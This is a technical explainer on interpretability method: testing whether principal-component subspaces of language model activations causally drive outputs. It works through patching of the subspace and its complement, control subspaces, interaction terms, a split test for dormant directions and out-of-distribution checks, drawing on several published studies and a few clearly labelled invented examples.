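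Some of this variation isn't due to the language itself, because a translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens. To test whether the language could still be identified from the complement, Punglia and colleagues removed the subspace completely and trained a linear classifier on what was left. The classifier was correct for at least 99.7% of the activations in every condition they tested, even when they removed a hundred dimensions.

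By contrast, when the researchers removed the ten-dimensional subspace of averages, the accuracy of a classifier they had trained beforehand fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three of the models. Someone who used only this classifier might have concluded that most of the language information was gone. Removing the first ten principal components, which they had found without language labels, lowered its accuracy by a similar amount, so the drop doesn't even show that the subspace is specific to language.

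Neither classifier shows what the model can use. Like the classifier trained beforehand, the later layers keep their original weights after an intervention, but they may detect the language from several directions at once, including some outside the subspace.

The researchers therefore also measured behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B. They tried 37 versions of an edit that weakened the subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it in the later ones, applied only to the prompt tokens. They counted how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the question, and how often it was both.

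| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten dimensions, half the standard strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One dimension, standard strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit with the highest accuracy made the model answer in the wrong language about a fifth of the time. Judged by accuracy alone, that edit would have looked like an improvement in reasoning. The one-dimensional edit raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language by 1.6 percentage points, but the researchers chose it using the same problems they used to measure the gain.

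Punglia and colleagues produced a similar trade-off without intervening on the activations. When they kept the question in its original language but gave the worked examples in English, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.78 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 64.71 points. Higher accuracy after intervening on the activations is therefore poor evidence that the subspace was interfering with reasoning.

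The 512-token limit on answers may also have contributed. Without any edit, 78.8% of the answers in Telugu reached the limit, so an edit that shifted answers into English could have raised accuracy just by making them shorter.

The model still answered in the right language about 80% of the time under the most accurate edit. This could be because the complement also carries the language, or because the edit only weakened the subspace and left some language information in it. Removing the subspace completely at all the relevant layers, and then measuring the language of the answers, would test the complement's role more directly.

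### Later layers that need both parts

In the example at the start of this section, the subspace and the complement contributed separately to the output, but later layers may also combine them so that the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the preference is s × g, where s again records the weekday and g is a signal in the complement that is 1 when the prompt asks for a day and 0 otherwise. Patching s changes the answer as long as the researcher leaves the complement unchanged. If the researcher sets the complement to its average over ordinary text, where g is nearly always 0, the patch has almost no effect. An average over prompts that ask for a day would keep g at 1, so the result depends on which prompts the researcher averages over.

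Most language models also combine the two parts in a less obvious way. Before each layer reads the residual stream, a normalization step rescales the whole activation to a roughly fixed length. If the part in the subspace has length a and the complement has length b, the subspace's part after rescaling is proportional to

a / √(a² + b²).

With a = 3 and b = 4, this is 0.6. Setting the complement to zero raises it to 1, so the signal from the subspace becomes two thirds stronger even if no later layer uses the complement. Setting the complement to its average usually has a similar but milder effect, because differences between prompts cancel in the average and make it shorter. This may partly explain why Engels and colleagues' weekday circle had a larger effect than their five principal components.

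The importance of the complement can also vary with the prompt. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines models that infer a task from examples in the prompt. Removing a subspace that represents the main training tasks harmed performance on those tasks but had little effect on unfamiliar ones. Intervening on an orthogonal subspace had little effect on the main tasks but removed nearly all the benefit that the model got from examples of unfamiliar ones. Tests on the main tasks alone would have missed the second subspace's importance.

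*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives a possible example of a subspace that works better with one complement than with another. It compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Replacing the trained model's values in a chosen "think subspace" with the original model's values removed 75% of the performance difference between the two. Patching the trained model's values into the original model produced only 50% of that difference.

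The effect of the values in the subspace may have depended on something that only the trained model had, either in the subspace's complement or in the model's weights. The asymmetry could also be partly noise, since patching a random subspace produced changes of −3% and 10% in the same two tests.

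## How to test whether a projection supports a causal claim

Suppose a researcher has projected activations onto k principal components, found a recognisable shape, and wants to claim that the subspace causes the model's answers. Each step below tests that claim by ruling out a different mistake.

1. State the claim, the output that will test it, and the layer and token position before looking at any results. This rules out settling afterwards for whichever claim the results happen to support.
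2. Name the vectors behind the variance share, and measure the share on prompts that played no part in fitting the projection. This rules out a high share that comes only from averaging or from having few prompts.
3. Measure the full patch. If it has little effect, there is little at this layer and token for a subspace to explain.
4. Patch the subspace alone, keeping the complement. A small effect rules out the claim that the subspace is enough.
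5. Patch the complement alone. A small effect rules out a second copy of the information that could produce the answer by itself.
6. Patch other subspaces, some with the same number of dimensions and some with the same variance. This rules out the possibility that any change of that size would have had the same effect.
7. Repeat the patches with more and fewer components. This rules out a result that depends on a lucky choice of k.
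8. Check that the patched activations and the outputs resemble natural ones. This makes it less likely that the effect runs through a pathway the model does not normally use.
9. Repeat the tests on prompts of a different kind. This rules out a result that holds for only one wording or dataset.

Weaker claims need fewer steps. One clear success at step 4 shows that changing the subspace can change behaviour. A researcher also needs the full patch and the controls to show that the subspace is sufficient, and needs the complement patch to show that it is necessary. The claim that the model ordinarily uses the subspace requires all nine steps, plus evidence about which components write to and read from the subspace.

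### The full patch as a reference

An experiment by Tanyel and Ayvaz shows why the full patch should come early. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B pairs of movie reviews that differed in one adjective and one verb, and measured its preference between "terrible" and "great". Replacing the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved this preference 9% as far as replacing the whole review did. Patching a direction they had trained with DAS moved it 86% as far. Without the full patch, the model would have appeared to store the sentiment in that direction.

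The denominator should be the effect of the full patch at the same layer and tokens, not the effect of changing the prompt, which can be larger or smaller. In Pythia-410M, for example, patching just the adjective and the verb had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole review.

If two prompts have the same length, patching every token position at one layer must have exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt, because the later layers receive no other input. Comparing the two effects is therefore a useful check on the code. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code for the CausalGym benchmark passed the two prompts' token positions in the wrong order, which affected 19 of its 29 tasks. When they corrected this, the effects of linear probes and differences between averages rose nearly to that of the full patch on those tasks, while the effect of PCA stayed low on most of them.

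### Recovered effects for the subspace and its complement

Let f(h) be the output and let Δ = h_source − h. The full patch changes the output by F = f(h + Δ) − f(h). The recovered effects of the subspace and the complement are

R_S = [f(h + PΔ) − f(h)] / F

R_C = [f(h + (I − P)Δ) − f(h)] / F.

If the rest of the network is linear, there is a fixed vector w such that f(h + v) − f(h) = w · v for any movement v. Then

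R_S + R_C = [w · PΔ + w · (I − P)Δ] / (w · Δ) = 1,

because the two parts of Δ add up to Δ. The sum is also one if the output is any function of the subspace plus any function of the complement, however curved those functions are. A different sum therefore means that the effect of changing one part depends on the value of the other. The remainder, 1 − R_S − R_C, measures this interaction. For moderately small changes it is approximately

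(PΔ)ᵀH(I − P)Δ / F,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Curvature within either part contributes equally to the full patch and to the patch of that part, so it cancels and only the cross term remains.

We can reasonably expect additivity near the output. In thirteen of the fourteen models that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, a linear approximation at the last state before the output predicted the effect of the full patch with a median error of 3.8% or less. Earlier in the network, attention and normalization give the two parts more opportunities to interact.

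The complement patch also tests whether the subspace is necessary. Since h + (I − P)Δ = h_source − PΔ, patching the complement into the destination produces the same activation as starting from the source and resetting only the subspace to its destination value. So 1 − R_C is the fraction of the full effect that disappears when the subspace does not change. R_S measures how sufficient the subspace is, and 1 − R_C measures how necessary it is. The two are equal when there is no interaction.

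Dividing the average effects is safer than averaging the ratios, because a pair of prompts with almost no full effect can have a very large ratio. Interactions with opposite signs can cancel when averaged, so a sum of one does not rule out interactions on individual prompts.

### Three invented cases

In the following cases, which are invented, a full patch moves the gap between two answers by 4.0 logits. (Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to tokens.)

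| Case | Subspace alone | Complement alone | R_S | R_C | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.125 | 0.85 | 0.1 logits |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 3.5 logits |

In case A, changing only the subspace produces 90% of the effect, and holding the subspace at its original value while changing everything else removes 90% of it. This result supports the causal hypothesis, and would support it equally well if the subspace captured 5% of the variance. It doesn't show that the subspace contains nothing else, or that every dimension in it matters.

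In case B, most of the effect comes from outside the subspace. If the subspace held 95% of the variance, the threshold rule would clearly have failed. The subspace still has some effect, so the result supports the weak claim that changing it can influence the output.

In case C, the subspace is necessary for the effect but far from sufficient. Patching it alone produces only 0.3 of the full 4.0 logits, and patching only the complement produces even less, so 95% of the effect disappears when the subspace keeps its old value. This case is the easiest to misread, because a researcher who patched only the subspace would conclude that it hardly matters. A later layer may respond only when both parts indicate the new answer, or each partial patch may fall short of a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives another reason not to treat a failed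 patch as proof of irrelevance, since the new value may be incompatible with the context around it.

The sum can also exceed one. If each part alone moved the gap by 3.8 logits, R_S and R_C would both be 0.95. Either part would then be nearly sufficient and neither would be necessary, as we would expect if the model stored the answer twice.

### A published test of both parts

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports patching both a subspace and its complement in Llama-3-8B. Each intact prompt contained twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a question. In the corrupted version, the examples did not follow a consistent relation. The researchers patched activations from the intact prompt into the corrupted one at layer 30, at the token where the model answers.

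| Patch | Accuracy | Recovered effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0 |
| Full activation | 65.5% | 1 |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 0.80 |
| 4,023-dimensional complement | 40.0% | 0 |

(The recovered effects are relative to the full patch. Tang and colleagues divide by the gap between the intact and corrupted prompts instead, which gives 78.8% for the subspace.)

This resembles case A, with a remainder of 0.20. The remainder might not come from an interaction in the network, because accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong. A complement patch that moved the right answer closer to first place on every prompt, but never into it, would also score zero. Reporting the change in logits would distinguish these possibilities.

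Tang and colleagues chose the 73 dimensions using the covariance between the activations and the target outputs, rather than ordinary PCA. They kept enough directions to capture 98% of that covariance's squared size, so the subspace may hold far less than 98% of the activation variance. The subspace also comes from layer 30 of 32, where the model may already have computed its answer. If so, the patch could be transferring "Paris" rather than the relation between countries and capitals, and swapping relations for the same entity does not distinguish between these possibilities.

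### Controls for dimension and variance

Tang and colleagues also tried to make the model follow a different relation by patching their subspace. This succeeded in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same dimension, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no patch. The random subspace is a weak control because it contains on average only 1.8% of any difference between activations. The subspace from the unrelated task is a better control because activations presumably vary more within it, though Tang and colleagues do not report that variance.

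A control subspace should ideally match the tested subspace in both dimension and variance. This is generally impossible for a PCA subspace, because no other subspace of the same dimension captures as much variance unless eigenvalues are tied. A control with more dimensions can match the variance, but if it is orthogonal to the PCA subspace, it can capture only the remaining variance, so no match is possible once the PCA subspace captures more than half. A researcher who follows a 90% or 95% rule therefore cannot compare disturbing the PCA subspace with an equally large disturbance outside it, unless the control moves activations further than they naturally vary.

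A calculation can partly replace the missing control. Let g be the gradient of the output, and split it into a part along Δ and a part g⊥ at right angles to Δ. For small changes, the effect of the subspace patch is

g · PΔ = (g · Δ) × ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖² + g⊥ · PΔ.

If the subspace is unrelated to the directions that later layers respond to, the last term is as likely to be positive as negative. The expected recovered effect is then ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², the share of the squared difference between source and destination that lies in the subspace. An unrelated subspace with 90% of the squared difference should therefore recover about 90% of the effect. If a subspace has only 2% of the squared difference but recovers 90% of the effect, the later layers are much more sensitive to changes within it than to changes outside it.

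This comparison is useful for reading *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), which studied models that answer questions about images. The images contradicted expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Turning the image grey weakened the models' preference for the answer the image supported. Vankadaru and DuTell then ran three LLaVA models on the original image and patched in activations from the grey copy, using only the first 256 principal components at the image tokens.

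The subspace patch recovered about nine tenths of the full patch's effect, which was no greater than the subspace's share of the variance. Subspaces with smaller shares recovered less, and Vankadaru and DuTell found no smaller subspace specific to the decision. Their controls included the next 256 components and random subspaces within the first 1,024 components, which hold more variance than random subspaces of the whole activation. The results suggest that the evidence from the image is spread over the high-variance directions roughly in proportion to their variance.

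The removal test is stronger evidence that the subspace has a specific role. Removing the subspace at the image tokens reversed 34–42% of the decisions in favour of the image but only 3–5% of those in favour of the model's expectation. If the removal mattered only because it was a large disturbance, it should have affected both kinds of decision more evenly. Removing the subspace at the token where the model answers did not produce this asymmetry.

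Another test uses the leading principal components as a control for a subspace found some other way. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* did this for its eight-dimensional "think subspace". Patching the think subspace removed 75% of the performance difference between the original and trained models, while patching the first eight principal components removed only 22%. Those components capture at least as much variance as any other eight dimensions of the length-normalized activations used to find them, so the think subspace's larger effect is unlikely to come from disturbing the activations more.

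The choice of control also mattered when Punglia and colleagues tested their language subspace on a classifier trained beforehand. Removing the language subspace lowered the classifier's accuracy about as much as removing unlabelled principal components did, so the drop was not evidence that the subspace is specific to language. A random subspace of the same dimension would have been misleading as the only control, because removing it left accuracy at 100%.

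To test features of a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can compare them with random control features that are active about as often and as strongly. A feature that is active with strength m on a fraction p of tokens has variance p(1 − p)m², so matching both roughly matches the variance. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used this control for 26 features associated with a model correcting itself under steering. Ablating those features reduced the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating the matched random features raised it to 4.2%, a statistically insignificant change.

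Removing a random subspace sometimes changes a model's behaviour more than removing the subspace under study. In Gemma-3, another model Vankadaru and DuTell tested, removing a random subspace reversed more image-based decisions than removing the fitted one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found this pattern more consistently in small models trained on brackets. A linear classifier could read a distance from one subspace, but removing 2, 4 or 8 of its dimensions had almost no effect on behaviour, while removing the same number of random dimensions substantially reduced accuracy.

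### Increasing the number of components

Testing a single value of k doesn't show how the effect builds up as k increases. The invented figures below are for two outputs of one network, so both have the same activations and therefore the same variance shares.

| Components | Variance share | Recovered effect, output 1 | Recovered effect, output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.92 | 0.01 |
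| 5 | 80% | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Plotted against the number of components, the share of variance captured would rise steeply at first and then flatten. The recovered effect on output 1 would jump at the second component and then stay nearly level. The recovered effect on output 2 would stay near zero until the tenth component and then rise sharply, where the variance curve is already almost flat. A 90% variance cutoff would keep eight more components than are needed to recover the effect on output 1 and still miss nearly all of the effect on output 2.

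The recovered effect, R_S, can fall as k grows, even though the variance share cannot. In a linear network, adding component i changes R_S by wᵢΔᵢ/(w · Δ), where wᵢ and Δᵢ are the parts of w and Δ along that component. This change is negative when the component moves the output in the opposite direction from the full patch. R_S may therefore rise above one before returning to one at the full patch, so the k with the largest effect does not necessarily describe the model best. Researchers who report the best k should choose it on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

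Plotting 1 − R_C on the same graph as R_S would also show whether the subspace becomes necessary before it becomes sufficient, because the vertical gap between the two curves is the interaction.

Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, studied networks that make predictions from a table of examples. On eight pairs of real datasets, they patched 64 directions, chosen without labels, in the 192-dimensional activations of TabPFN 2.5. In all but one pair, the patch carried 85–95% of the examples' causal effect on the predictions. The 64 directions are a third of the dimensions, so the effect is concentrated but not confined to two dimensions.

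In a smaller network of the same kind, they ranked the principal components by their correlation with the frequency of a wave in the data. Patching the top 16 components transferred 0.68 of the effect, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions. Ranking by relevance can therefore find a useful subspace with few dimensions, but that subspace is less independent of the hypothesis than one chosen by PCA alone.

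### The split test for dormant pathways

A trained direction needs a further test, because it may combine a direction that varies but has no effect with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues look for such mixtures by dividing the direction in two. Let W be the matrix through which the later layers read the activation. Any direction v is the sum of a part that W can read and a part that it cannot:

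v = v_read + v_unread, where v_read = W⁺Wv and Wv_unread = 0.

(W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, so W⁺W projects onto the directions that W can read.) The researcher then patches along each part separately.

Dropping the unread part of a direction can change a patch's effect, even though later layers ignore that part. The effect would stay the same if the researcher made the original movement and deleted only its unread part. But the size of a patch depends on how much the source and destination differ along the chosen direction, so changing the direction can also change the size. The original patch moves the activation by (v · Δ)v, while the patch along the readable part moves it by (v_read · Δ)v_read. If the prompts differ only along the unread part, v_read · Δ is zero and the effect vanishes.

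In GPT-2's layer 8 neurons, patching only the readable part of the learned direction retained less than a third of the effect, and patching only the unread part had no effect. If the layer affects the rest of the model only through W, the unread part must have no effect, so patching it also checks that the researcher has used the right matrix.

Many components read from the residual stream, so the choice of W is less clear there. Makelov and colleagues used the query matrices of the three attention heads that copy the right name. The part of their residual stream direction that those heads can read kept most of the direction's effect, but the part they cannot read still reduced the preference by 13.9%. Presumably other components read some of it. They also obtained a direction from the gradient of the heads' attention scores, without training it on the model's answers. The readable part of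 this direction had nearly all of the full direction's effect (106.5% out of 111.5%).

Losing the effect in the split test casts doubt on the causal claim but doesn't refute it, since Wu and colleagues showed that even a direction everyone accepts can fail the test. The loss is stronger evidence against the claim when the full patch also has no effect, as in those neurons.

### Whether the patched model behaves naturally

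For each patched activation, a researcher can measure the distance to the nearest natural activation and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring natural activations. The researcher should measure distance over the whole activation, because checking one coordinate at a time would miss the unnatural combinations that Grant and colleagues described.

One can also check how the patch affects the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated their patches with all later attention patterns fixed at their original values. At the verb in the movie review, the effect of the learned direction fell from 0.86 to 0.09, about the same as the full patch. So most of the learned direction's effect came from changing where the model attended. Across six small models, full patches kept about 90% of their total effect with attention patterns fixed, so fixing them does not remove every effect.

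An edit's effect on the rest of the output matters as well as the intended change. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, edited the activations of four language models on 210 open-ended prompts. They measured how often the intended topic appeared and whether the text remained grammatical, consistent and relevant. They compared methods using edits of equal size, because the same multiplier can produce edits of very different sizes with different methods. The edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

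### New kinds of prompts

A projection can pass all of these tests on one dataset and fail on another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening ones. Their accuracy was perfect on familiar arrangements, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% on strings with deeper nesting than any in training.

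The second layer finds the matching bracket by comparing two sets of vectors, called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to find their leading directions. They then projected all keys and queries onto the first few directions and ran the simplified model to get its predictions.

With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the two models' predictions differed considerably, although the original still got nearly all of them right. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The leading directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That is usually enough to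 find the right bracket in a familiar arrangement, but new arrangements require the exact depth.

The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same on characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest on tasks that require precise copying or matching. When they reduced one head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in one of the other languages.

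The gap did not appear for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other features of real code also indicate which bracket comes next. In a third task, translating instructions into commands, the gap was absent for new combinations with the verb "jump" and small for longer sequences. Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only the keys and queries of individual heads, so the size of the gap may be different for projections of the residual stream in a large model.

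More recent work on other interventions supports the same conclusion. Vankadaru and DuTell used one set of surprising images to choose 20 attention heads in each model. In eight of nine models, amplifying these heads made the model's answers follow the image more often than amplifying random heads did. On a second set of images, the chosen heads had a larger effect than random ones in only five models.

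New prompts can also expose a learned direction's excess effect, but only if they differ enough from the prompts used to learn it. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, DAS directions tested on held-out examples of the same kind still had a larger effect than changing the whole prompt. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or template.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the projection to both the original data and the new kind of data could narrow the gap. This would not help if a feature that matters only in unfamiliar cases still had too little variance to be among the leading components.
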